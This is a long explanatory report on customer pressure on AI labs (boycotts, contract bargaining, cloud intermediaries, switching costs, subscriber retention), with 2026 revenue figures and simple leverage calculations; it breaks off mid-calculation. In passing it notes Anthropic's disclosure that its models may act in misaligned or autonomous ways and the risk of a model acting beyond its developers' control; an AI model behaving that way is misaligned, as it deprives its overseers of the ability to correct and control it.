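# Customer pressure on AI labs through purchasing, insurance, boycotts and withheld content

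## How can a paying customer influence an AI lab?

An AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, that trains its own leading general-purpose AI models. It needs money from customers, insurance, and large quantities of text, images and recordings to train its models. Anyone who supplies any of these can in principle refuse or attach conditions. Customer pressure means using that power to change what a lab does. If the aim is safety, the change might be longer testing before a release, access for outside inspectors, or a limit on how armies and police forces use a model.

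### What a lab sells and what it has to obtain

Most people use a lab's models through a chatbot, which the lab offers free with limits and in fuller versions by subscription. Organisations buy "seats", which are accounts for their staff. Software companies buy access through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model, and pay by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, an investment firm's account of Anthropic's business, describes API customers who pay for what they use with no minimum commitment, larger firms that reserve capacity at a fixed rate, and individuals who subscribe from $20 a month. According to the research firm Sacra, developers can also reach Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some of the lab's customers therefore deal day to day with a cloud company. Governments buy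 through procurement, the formal process of choosing a supplier and setting contract terms.

These buyers differ greatly in bargaining power. A subscriber accepts the lab's standard terms, while a bank or a ministry can have its lawyers negotiate. A free user has no payment to withhold, but a lab that wants a large audience may still not want to lose that user.

Customers buy from a lab, while insurers and creators supply things it needs. An insurer can refuse to cover a lab or charge it more. A newspaper or musician can try to keep their work out of training data, or license it on conditions.

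### Leaving, bargaining and rewarding a rival

The simplest way for a customer to influence an AI lab is to stop buying from it. When people do this to punish a company, they are boycotting it, as some ChatGPT users did in 2026. In a buycott, people deliberately buy from a company to reward it. With chatbots the two tend to go together, because someone who cancels one subscription usually still wants an assistant and pays a competitor instead. The choice of competitor matters, because a boycott that moves revenue from a careful lab to a careless one makes things worse.

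A customer who would rather stay with a lab can bargain before signing or threaten to leave. Threatening to leave is easier than leaving, and a large buyer can repeat the threat at every renewal. Such a buyer can hope to obtain a safety assurance, meaning a promise or piece of evidence about safety that the buyer can hold the lab to, such as a test result, a right to audit or a term in the contract.

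### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave these responses their standard names in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving a failing organisation. Voice means complaining to it, or about it, in the hope of improving it. Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly after their most demanding customers moved their goods to lorries. Losing those customers did not push the management to reform, and it removed the people most likely to complain.

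Economists had mostly trusted exit, and Hirschman thought they undervalued speech. The journalist Roger Lowenstein (2013) recalls Hirschman's reply to Milton Friedman, who had written that parents could express their views about schools "directly" by moving their children to another school. Hirschman remarked that a non-economist might suppose that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them".

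Customers who leave an AI lab without stating a demand can push it in the wrong direction. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026 than before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the possible reasons: problems over the retention of customers' data with its model Fable, users' dislike of several of its other models, an impressive competitor from OpenAI, and the season, which some observers blamed. If a few thousand customers had also left that summer because they thought Anthropic was taking too many risks, nobody could have identified them from the revenue figures. A lab naturally responds to a fall in sales by making its product better or cheaper, and if it is in a hurry to improve the product, it may test it less.

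Voice gives a company more information than exit does, but it takes more effort. Writing to a company takes time, a lone complaint seldom changes anything, and everyone benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they joined it, so many people leave the work to others. *Taking Voice Seriously* retells Hirschman's example of drivers who think a manufacturer's cars are dangerous. They can each switch to another maker, or they can join together and press the company to build safer cars.

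Leaving and complaining can also strengthen each other. A complaint gets more attention when the customer could plausibly leave. But if the customers who care most about safety leave first, the lab is left with those who care less. Hirschman thought loyalty could help by keeping discontented members long enough for them to speak up.

*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) provides some evidence on when companies respond to customers, using messages that passengers sent to the main US airlines on Twitter. Passengers complained more when flights ran late, especially in markets where the airline operated a large share of the flights, and airlines were more likely to reply to passengers in those markets. The economists interpret voice (complaining to a company rather than leaving it) as part of an ongoing understanding between company and customer, which a company with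 a strong position is more likely to honor. Since only a handful of companies make leading AI models, voice may play a larger role in this market than in one with hundreds of sellers. But the passengers were complaining about their own late flights, and replying on Twitter is a much smaller step than changing a policy.

ChatGPT users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o against OpenAI's withdrawal of a model called GPT-4o. Some of them regarded the model as a companion, and *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, argues that they could not simply take their "AI friend" to another provider. Switching would not help them, so they protested. They wanted to keep a product they loved, which shows that customers do not always press labs to be more cautious.

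### Three things a buyer can mean by "safety"

A buyer who asks for a safe model may want a reliable and secure product: one that does not invent facts, delete files, insult the buyer's own customers or let hackers in. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models the market for this kind of safety mathematically. One lab supplies a model to several competing firms. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers, through a damaged reputation or a penalty. Tsoy writes each firm's cost per unit of output as

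c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of data that has gone into safety training, b is the extra cost that errors cause, β measures how quickly more training removes them, and a is the cost that would remain after perfect training. Each agency gains from a larger n, so it will either train the model further on its own data or pay the lab to do so.

Competition between the agencies generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The lab, however, may spend too little, because its training benefits every agency but it keeps only part of the gain after bargaining with each of them over fees. These results are theoretical, and Tsoy's analysis covers only everyday errors, expressly excluding catastrophic risks.

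Safety can also mean protecting the buyer's data. A law firm wants to know whether the lab keeps its documents, who can read them, and whether the lab will use them to train its next model. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's slower quarter, which suggests that buyers act on these concerns.

The final concern is protecting the public from severe harm. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers, or it might act on its own in ways its developers cannot stop. Most of the victims would never have bought anything from the lab.

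One precaution can serve more than one of these purposes. A lab that keeps intruders out of its systems protects its customers' files and makes it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model. But many precautions against severe harm do nothing for the individual buyer. For example, three more months of testing for biological risks will delay a chatbot's release without making it any better at summarising contracts.

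### Why buyers have little reason to pay for public safety

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who are not party to a sale. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is an early discussion of what externalities mean for AI. It starts by arguing that if buyers know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, they will pay less for a dangerous product or avoid it, which gives its maker a reason to improve it.

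The first obstacle to customer influence is that buyers of AI, much like passengers relying on aviation software, cannot judge how safe the product is. They could wait to see which products fail, but that is a poor method when a failure might be catastrophic or irreversible.

Better information would not remove the externality, which is the harm to people who are not part of the sale. The paper gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase, as well as the driver, but a driver will pay for brakes mainly to protect the people inside the car. With AI, a far larger share of the harm may fall on people outside the sale, and some could fall on future generations, who cannot penalise anyone.

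A precaution can be worth far more to the world than to a lab's customers, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a precaution costs a lab $100 million and spares the world $1 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over eight billion people. It is plainly worth having, but each person gains only 12.5 cents. If the lab has 50 million paying customers, the precaution costs $2 per customer, and their combined gain is about $6 million. Customers who think only of themselves will not pay for it. They also can't buy the protection individually, because it can't be limited to those who pay.

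The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. It mentions sexual images made without the subject's consent. In that case the buyer wants the image, so their interest may directly oppose the victim's. Askell and colleagues also point out that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to disasters that would bankrupt it many times over.

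Boycotts exist because some customers will give something up to help strangers. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models a firm that can pay to avoid causing damage, which benefits society whenever the damage is greater than the cost of avoiding it. Each consumer gives other people's welfare a weight between zero and one. Those with a high enough weight may boycott the firm, which lowers its value and gives its managers a reason to clean up, but selfish consumers undo part of this effect by buying more from it. Unless the most public-spirited consumers would pay most of the clean-up cost themselves, the only outcome in the model is that nobody boycotts and no firm changes. Even when a boycott starts, it cannot achieve the best result for society unless everybody cares a good deal about others.

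The model is about pollution. Unlike prices in the model, AI subscription prices do not fall automatically when customers leave, but a lab that is short of computing power can use what the boycotters give up to serve somebody else, which has a similar effect. Voice looks much more promising in the same paper, because a majority of shareholders who care even slightly about others can vote for the socially best policy. That result does not carry over to customers, who have no vote.

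The profit motive may still give labs some reason to invest in safety. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that a company that releases risky models could lose its users' trust and its reputation, so a lab that plans years ahead may invest more in safety than short-term competition would suggest. It also says that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking. Some labs also have duties beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit, the responsible development of AI. This allows its directors to spend money on public safety, but customers cannot force them to.

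### When pressure becomes leverage

Leverage is the ability to change a lab's decision by making refusal worse for the lab than agreement. Whether a customer has leverage depends on four conditions.

The customer must be able to leave. A threat to leave is not credible if the alternatives are much worse, or if switching would mean rebuilding software and retraining staff, because the lab will usually know this too.

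Losing the customer must also matter to the lab. An individual subscriber can cancel in a minute but matters less to the lab than a major corporate customer, which may need months to leave. Campaigners consider this when choosing targets. Johnston, who came to AI from animal advocacy, said one campaign began with Cognition, a maker of AI coding software, partly because it was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this".

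The size of the loss needed to sway a lab depends on what the customer asks for. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient and can calculate the added cost in advance. Promising to tell customers about security incidents would be a similarly modest expense for a lab, but promising to stop developing more powerful models would cost much more. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's plan as having AI speed up the building of better AI, and the company says that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. No ordinary boycott could outweigh the threat of losing that race. But close competition also means that a fairly small loss of customers or time can hurt a lab.

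The third condition is a specific demand that a lab can accept or refuse, such as "Do not release a model until this named outside group has tested it for these dangers, and publish the results." A lab can easily agree to "Take safety seriously" without committing to anything. Writing a specific demand takes expertise, and for some of the worst risks the experts have not settled what the right test would be.

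Finally, someone must be able to check compliance. Johnston's *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* warns that pressure on a company's reputation can easily reward it for looking better without becoming better. A lab might publish a longer safety document without changing its practices, and a customer who couldn't tell the difference would reward it anyway. Audit rights, published test results and enforceable contract terms are therefore more useful to a buyer than a statement of principles.

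## Whose money do AI labs depend on?

How much a lab minds losing a customer depends first on how much of its income that customer provides. Anthropic's dependence on its customers is much easier to judge than OpenAI's because Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, while OpenAI is still privately owned and the public learns of its results mostly through the press.

### Anthropic's large business customers

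Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. About 80% came from businesses that pay by usage, and most of the remaining $3.2 billion or so came from subscriptions (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.96 billion, according to an updated version of the S-1 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

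A small number of buyers provide much of this money. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, but only about 250 spent more than $10 million. The five largest accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue between January and September, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. This is an average of about $1.7 billion each.

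Two of Anthropic's biggest customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025. Anthropic did not name them, but some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two tools for writing software (程, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*). Both tools let programmers choose between models from several labs. If the guess is right, these customers could move work away from Anthropic more easily than most, but they would probably do so when their own users came to prefer another model.

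Most large customers can reduce their spending or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, equal to about two months of sales at its third-quarter pace. The company has been offering discounts to businesses that sign for several years and promise a minimum spend. A business that accepts gives up much of its power to leave until the contract ends, so it should ask for any safety terms it wants before signing.

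AI bills are small for the companies that pay them. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. These companies would therefore risk little of their own money in a dispute with Anthropic over safety, though the sums may also be too small to interest a chief executive.

The reported revenue split does not show government sales separately. A $200 million government contract would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September, but a dispute with a government can harm a lab by more than the loss of one contract. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration among the risks the company disclosed to investors. As part of that conflict, the Pentagon labeled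 Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security.

Anthropic also warned investors that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Because Anthropic has so few long contracts, a failure that damaged its reputation could reduce its revenue within days. Despite this warning, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal company.

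### OpenAI's subscribers and businesses

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that business customers provided more than half of it. Revenue from businesses had doubled in three months, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), so businesses accounted for about three-quarters of the growth.

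Consumers still matter much more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers in June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). If they all paid the $20 monthly price of the Plus plan, they would bring in $3 billion a quarter. The true figure depends on how many have cheaper or more expensive plans. OpenAI has also been testing advertisements on free users and on subscribers to its Go plan. The reported figures do not separate out advertising revenue, but if it grows, free users will be able to reduce OpenAI's income by leaving, because advertisers pay for their attention.

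By the end of November, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year. They had not grown for two months, and sales for the quarter were nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A lab has more reason to worry about a boycott when it is already missing its sales targets.

### The cloud companies' double position

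Anthropic got 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A business can buy software in these marketplaces on the account it already uses to rent computers. The cloud companies keep part of the price. Reuters estimated that Amazon and Google took about 16 cents of each dollar they handled in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

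The same companies supply much of the computing power that Anthropic needs. It has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121 billion with Google. They also own shares in Anthropic. Amazon has invested $18 billion, and in the second quarter of 2026 it raised the recorded value of its stake by about $50.5 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. All three sell their own models in competition with Anthropic's. Microsoft is also a long-standing investor in OpenAI.

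A cloud company could use this position to demand safer AI, for example by refusing to offer a model until an outside group had tested it. But any delay would cost the cloud company sales fees and computing revenue, and might lower the value of its shares. If it made the demand anyway, the lab could suspect it of trying to hold back a competitor.

A bank that buys Anthropic's models through Amazon can switch to another lab's model in the same marketplace, and Amazon will still collect a fee. If the bank chooses Google's own model, Google gains a sale, but its Anthropic shares may lose a little value. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that depending on a few partners creates conflicts of interest and could affect its access to computing power. The cloud companies can also see what Anthropic charges.

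A supplier may have more leverage than any customer. Anthropic expects its payments to SpaceX for computing to reach $3.1 billion a month, and either side can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX belongs to Elon Musk's group of companies, which also develops the rival Grok models.

### When a threat outweighs its cost

A lab that thinks only about money should give in to a threat when

p × R × m × T > C

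In this formula, p is the chance that the customers will leave if the lab refuses, R is the revenue they provide in a year, and m is the margin, the share of that revenue left after the cost of serving them. T is the number of years for which the lab would lose them, and C is the cost of doing what they ask. Only the chance of leaving that the refusal adds should count towards p, because customers who will leave anyway have nothing to bargain with. When many people make the same threat, p can be the share of them who are likely to carry it out.

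Anthropic's accounts give a rough value for m, the margin. Kahn reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year, which leaves about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue. Cloud companies' fees, at the 2025 rate, would take about eight cents more on average. Setting m at 75% allows for some other costs. The calculation excludes the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on computing for research, because losing a customer would not reduce that spending.

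Ten million dollars is a guess at the cost of an extra safety test. It would pay twenty specialists $300,000 each and leave $4 million for computing. The example below assumes that they can finish without delaying the release.

Delaying a model costs far more. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a three-month delay had prevented all of that growth for one quarter, the company would have lost about $4 billion at a 75% margin. That estimate is too high if customers would have bought more of the existing models in the meantime, and too low if some would have switched to a competitor and stayed.

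| Threat to Anthropic | Revenue at stake | Loss at a 75% margin | Chance of loss that justifies a $10 million test | What would match a $4 billion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million $20-a-month subscribers leave for a year | $240 million | $180 million | 5.6% | About 22 million subscribers leaving for a year |
| One of the five largest customers leaves for a year | $2.2 billion | $1.7 billion | 0.6% | The same customer staying away for 2.4 years |
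| A government cancels a contract worth $200 million in total | $200 million | $150 million | 6.7% | About 27 such contracts |

The extra test costs so little that even quite a weak threat to leave would justify it. Anthropic would lose as much from 56,000 subscribers leaving for a year as from paying for the test. Even a 1% chance of losing one of its largest customers would be enough to justify the expense. But it is hard to convince the lab that a customer would leave over a test, and few customers have given it any reason to think so.

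No single customer could make a three-month delay worthwhile for Anthropic by threatening to leave for a year. If its five largest customers made that threat together, the delay would be worthwhile only if Anthropic thought there was at least about an even chance that they would all leave. OpenAI's revenue grew by about $3.3 billion in the third quarter, so on the same assumptions about 14 million of its 50 million subscribers would have to leave for a year to match the cost of a three-month delay.

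Some demands would cost a lab more than a test but less than a delay. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. Some outside experts suspect that many of these customers were using Anthropic's models to train competing ones. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Meeting a campaign's demand for much stricter enforcement could therefore cost Anthropic about as much revenue as losing one of its largest customers.

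### What the formula leaves out

Bad publicity from a boycott can put off people who never took part. The boycott can also affect the lab's staff. Anthropic has about $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee, and researchers who sympathise with the protesters may be harder to replace than lost subscribers. Complying might also win customers from other labs, which would lower C and could even make the safer choice profitable. All of these effects strengthen the customers' position.

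A lab may resist customer pressure because it worries that giving in once will encourage more demands. It may also lose customers who want the opposite if it complies, such as a government that objects to limits on military use.

### Investors and scarce computing

AI labs get money from investors as well as customers. Anthropic had more than $134 billion in cash and similar assets before it sold any shares to the public. Losing one of its largest customers for a year would reduce its revenue by less than 2% of that sum. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's figures, so its customers covered slightly less than half of its costs. It was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A lab can survive a boycott that would ruin an ordinary business as long as investors are willing to fund losses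 on this scale.

But investors are paying for future growth, and customers can make them doubt it. OpenAI's valuation was about 25 times its annual revenue. If one million $20-a-month subscribers left, and investors expected the loss to be permanent and applied the same ratio, they would value the company at $6 billion less. Compared with that loss, a $10 million test looks even cheaper. The threat of a lower valuation does little to help customers who want a delay, because investors would also value the lab less if it released its next model late.

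Anthropic cannot fund itself from its cash indefinitely. It has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, and told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for them.

Shortages of computing power also weaken a boycott. The lab can give the computing power boycotters would have used to customers it has kept waiting, or rent less of the expensive extra capacity that an analyst describes in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter. If it could recover 80% of the lost profit in these ways, losing one million subscribers would cost it $36 million over a year instead of $180 million. The chance of losing them would then have to be at least 28%, rather than 5.6%, to justify the test.

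The effect reverses if demand falls. Anthropic must make minimum payments for much of its computing whether it uses the machines or not. If machines were idle and nobody was waiting to use them, Anthropic would save almost nothing when a customer left, so it would lose nearly the full price the customer had been paying.

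## How easily do customers move from one lab to another?

The credibility of a customer's threat to leave depends largely on how much money, time and work they would lose by switching providers. Individual subscribers lose little, and records of their card payments show how often they switch.

### How long subscribers stay

Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied US consumers' card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between January 2021 and April 2026. Their data, from the payments company Fiserv, cover 174 million people and 114 billion transactions. To be more confident of seeing each person's main card, they used only months with at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million people, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. The study excludes free users and business accounts.

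In April 2026 only 2.9% of these consumers paid any of the four labs; 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all who paid had plans costing $30 a month or less. People earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning less than $50,000. Other estimates are similar or somewhat higher. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) puts the share of households that pay at 3%, and *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts the share of consumers who pay at 4.5% across ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

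Most subscribers leave within a year. The share still paying after twelve months ranged from 20% to 45% across the four labs. Of first-time OpenAI subscribers, 77% were still paying after one month, 65% after three, 55% after six and about 45% after twelve (Faisal 2026, *Harvard Study*). Anthropic kept about 30% for a year, and Google kept the smallest share. Netflix and Spotify kept roughly 70% in the same data.

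Economists at the bank PNC have found that AI subscribers are becoming less likely to cancel. That finding and these figures can both be true, because retention can be low and still rising. Egan and colleagues could measure a full year only for people who had subscribed by April 2025, so their one-year figures would barely reflect any improvement among later customers. Subscribers also become less likely to leave the longer they stay. OpenAI lost 23% of its new subscribers in the first month, but only about 3% a month between the sixth month and the twelfth. As long-standing subscribers make up more of a lab's customers, its overall retention will rise even if new customers leave as quickly as before. The card data may also exaggerate departures, because a person who starts paying through an app store can look like one who has cancelled.

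High turnover makes a boycott less costly to the lab, because many of the boycotters would soon have left anyway. On Faisal's figures, a new ChatGPT subscriber pays for about seven of the first twelve months. One million new $20-a-month subscribers are therefore worth about $140 million to OpenAI in their first year, rather than the $240 million they would pay if they all stayed. Subscribers who have already stayed for a year are worth more, so OpenAI would lose more revenue if a campaign persuaded them to leave.

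Subscribers switch more around major model releases. Anthropic's share of buyers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6, although some people also changed chatbots for political reasons that year. Nordqvist points out that card records can show that someone switched but not why. If people change labs whenever a better model appears, boycotters may well come back when the lab they left releases one.

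Some people pay for more than one provider at once, which economists call multihoming. A person with two subscriptions can cancel one in protest and still have an assistant. Egan and colleagues found that multihoming was common but had declined as the labs' models became more capable.

### How interchangeable the labs are

A person who pays both OpenAI and Anthropic may find that the two services work better together, or may just like AI a great deal. Only in the second case would they readily drop one service for the other. To separate these explanations, Egan and colleagues extended a model of demand that the economist Matthew Gentzkow published in 2007. Their model estimates how much people like each service, whether people who like one tend to like the others, and how much a second subscription adds once they have the first. Following the same people over time helps because, if they tend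 to drop ChatGPT soon after taking up Claude, the two are substitutes, however much those people like AI.

In a simplified version, what a customer gains each month from having both services is

v₁ + v₂ + Γ − p₁ − p₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the values of the two services to that customer in dollars, p₁ and p₂ are their prices, and Γ (gamma) is the value added or lost by having both. Γ is negative when the services do much the same things.

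Suppose a customer values ChatGPT at $30 a month and Claude at $28, and each costs $20. ChatGPT alone gives a gain of $10 and Claude alone a gain of $8. If Γ is −$5, having both gives a gain of $13, so the customer pays for both. If the services grow more alike and Γ falls to −$15, having both gives a gain of only $3, so the customer keeps ChatGPT alone. OpenAI could then easily lose the customer by raising its price. At $23, ChatGPT would give a gain of $7, which makes Claude the better deal even though the customer still values ChatGPT at $30.

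Egan and colleagues found that consumers differ a lot in how much they like AI but much less in which lab they prefer, and that they increasingly treat the labs' services as substitutes.

They are also very sensitive to price. Faisal reports the paper's estimate that a 10% price rise would cut demand by 46%, and 中财网's *哈佛研报警示AI订阅高流失危机 可持续盈利面临挑战* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, gives the same figure. That is a price elasticity of −4.6, meaning that the quantity bought falls by 4.6% for each 1% rise in price. It is unclear from either source whether the estimate is for one lab raising its price or for all of them doing so. It fits a single lab much better, since people who like AI but care little about who provides it would mostly respond by changing provider.

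Strictly, an elasticity describes how demand responds to a very small change in price. If it stays at −4.6 as the price rises, a 10% increase reduces subscribers by about 35% rather than 46%, because each small increase removes a percentage of the subscribers who remain. The examples below assume this constant elasticity.

### What businesses do

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines software that calls models through an API. It uses public data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models, and company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

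Developers on OpenRouter switched between labs quickly. Anthropic accounted for half of all use in early 2025, Google accounted for just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both in late August with a cheap coding model. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed in February.

But changing models does not always mean changing labs. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other labs' models hardly changed. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly young companies that make apps, and they have chosen a tool that makes switching easy, so banks and hospitals probably switch less often than they do.

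Businesses do not choose AI models on price alone. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet their share of tokens on OpenRouter was only about 25% in January 2025, and after rising to 45% in August it fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers worry about privacy, customer support or an unfamiliar brand. Businesses that choose closed models are evidently paying for something besides test scores, but it may not be public safety.

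Azure records show that the share of companies using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of those companies sent over 90% of their work to a single model, so they were probably trying out the others. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so a company that used two models may have bought both from OpenAI. Far fewer than half of the companies in the records can have had a second lab ready to take over their work.

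### Why the two elasticities differ

Several cloud companies often host the same open-weight model, each at its own price. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host charging 1% more for such a model handles about 1.11% fewer tokens a day (a price elasticity of −1.11). A customer who changes hosts is still using the same developer's model, so the estimate doesn't measure switching between labs or show that businesses are much less sensitive to price than consumers.

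The −4.6, by contrast, concerns how many people subscribe to a service. It comes from a model in which consumers can choose among labs or stop paying for AI altogether.

The −1.11 estimate reflects price changes from one day to the next. A business may not notice these or may have fixed its choice of host in advance, which could explain why customers seem less sensitive to price than one might expect when the products are identical. OpenRouter's software also makes some of the choices, so the estimate partly reflects how engineers set up that software.

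Demirer and colleagues could not use this method for closed models, because the price of a closed model hardly varies from one host to another. It therefore remains unknown how many businesses would leave Anthropic for OpenAI over a 5% price difference. Business customers in general tend to stay with their suppliers. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) cites a survey in which the median business software company kept 91% of its revenue from existing customers over a year. That figure counts revenue rather than customers and covers ordinary software, so it is only a loose guide to how likely businesses are to stay with an AI lab.

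### How routing works

Routing software sends each request to whichever model or host suits it best by price, speed or quality. With a service such as OpenRouter it works roughly like this:

1. A developer connects an app to OpenRouter once, instead of connecting it separately to every lab, and buys credit. OpenRouter charges a fee of 5.5% on the purchase.
2. The developer chooses a model for each kind of task and can name a fallback in case it fails.
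3. When a user of the app asks a question, the app sends it to OpenRouter.
4. If several companies host the chosen model, OpenRouter compares their prices, delays and speeds and picks one.
5. If the model is unavailable, OpenRouter sends the request to the fallback.
6. The answer comes back in a standard format, so the app needs no new code for each lab.

A company with this arrangement can stop using a lab by changing a setting. It can also increase the pressure gradually, for example by moving 10% of its requests elsewhere this month and more later if the lab will not negotiate. But routing by price and speed does not reward a lab for being careful. Unless the customer adds safety to the criteria, perhaps by excluding labs that have not published certain test results, routing makes it easier for a cheaper competitor to take work from a lab that spends more on testing.

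### What ties a customer down

To switch labs, a customer needs to be able to send requests to the new lab and also needs the new model to do the job as well as the old one.

Companies write long prompts that tell a model how to behave, and they adjust the wording until the model gives good results. With the same prompts, another model might write longer answers, refuse different requests or format a table in a way the company's software cannot read. Before switching, the company has to retest its important tasks and rewrite the prompts that fail.

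Agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, are harder to move. An agent that handles refunds might read an email, look up an order, check the company's policy, make the payment and write a reply. Small differences between models add up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a fifty-step task without error about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 36%. A replacement that looks nearly as good in conversation may therefore be much worse as an agent.

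*The AI boom is following a familiar script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres, argues that switching costs will compound as companies build workflows, skills and agents around a single model, tying them more closely to one lab. *Competition in GenAI*, by the think tank cep, also names switching costs as a risk to competition. These are forecasts rather than measurements. AI could also lower these costs, since an agent can do some of the work of rewriting prompts and testing a replacement.

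Labs can use their prices to keep customers on their own tools. On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their monthly allowance with outside agent software such as OpenClaw, according to 极客公园's *为什么AI服务订阅制，注定会走向消亡？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the decline of flat-rate AI plans. Subscribers who wanted to keep using such software had to pay by usage. This gives them a reason to use Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, and those who build their work around it will find it harder to change labs.

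Stored information also discourages switching. A chatbot that remembers a user's projects, family and preferences gives more useful answers than one that knows nothing about them. Users can often copy their old conversations, but a competitor's chatbot may not use them as effectively. In January 2026 Google began connecting its Gemini chatbot to people's Gmail, photos, YouTube and searches. A customer who left Gemini for a safer lab would lose those connections along with the chatbot. Lisa notes that this kind of integration may be what keeps subscribers from leaving.

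Large organisations must also approve a new supplier. Their security staff check where the data will go and who can read it, their lawyers review the contract, and someone has to train the employees. Many of these organisations have promised to spend a minimum amount with a cloud company, often in return for a discount. If that company does not offer the new lab's models, buying them elsewhere makes the minimum harder to reach. Google's Gemini models, for example, were available only through Google when Demirer and colleagues collected their data.

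The cost of switching limits what a business can credibly demand. Suppose moving to a new lab would occupy three of a company's engineers for two months. At $200,000 a year each, their time costs $100,000. If the new lab is equally good, the company will leave only over something worth more than $100,000 to it, and its current lab can safely refuse any smaller demand. A company that has already approved a second lab and tested its main tasks there has paid most of this cost in advance, so it can credibly threaten to leave without moving any work.

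### What happens if one lab raises its price

Suppose a lab with one million subscribers raises its $20 plan to $21 to pay for safety testing, and its competitors do not. Subscribers place no value on the tests. The price has risen by 5%, so at a constant elasticity of −4.6 the share of subscribers who stay is

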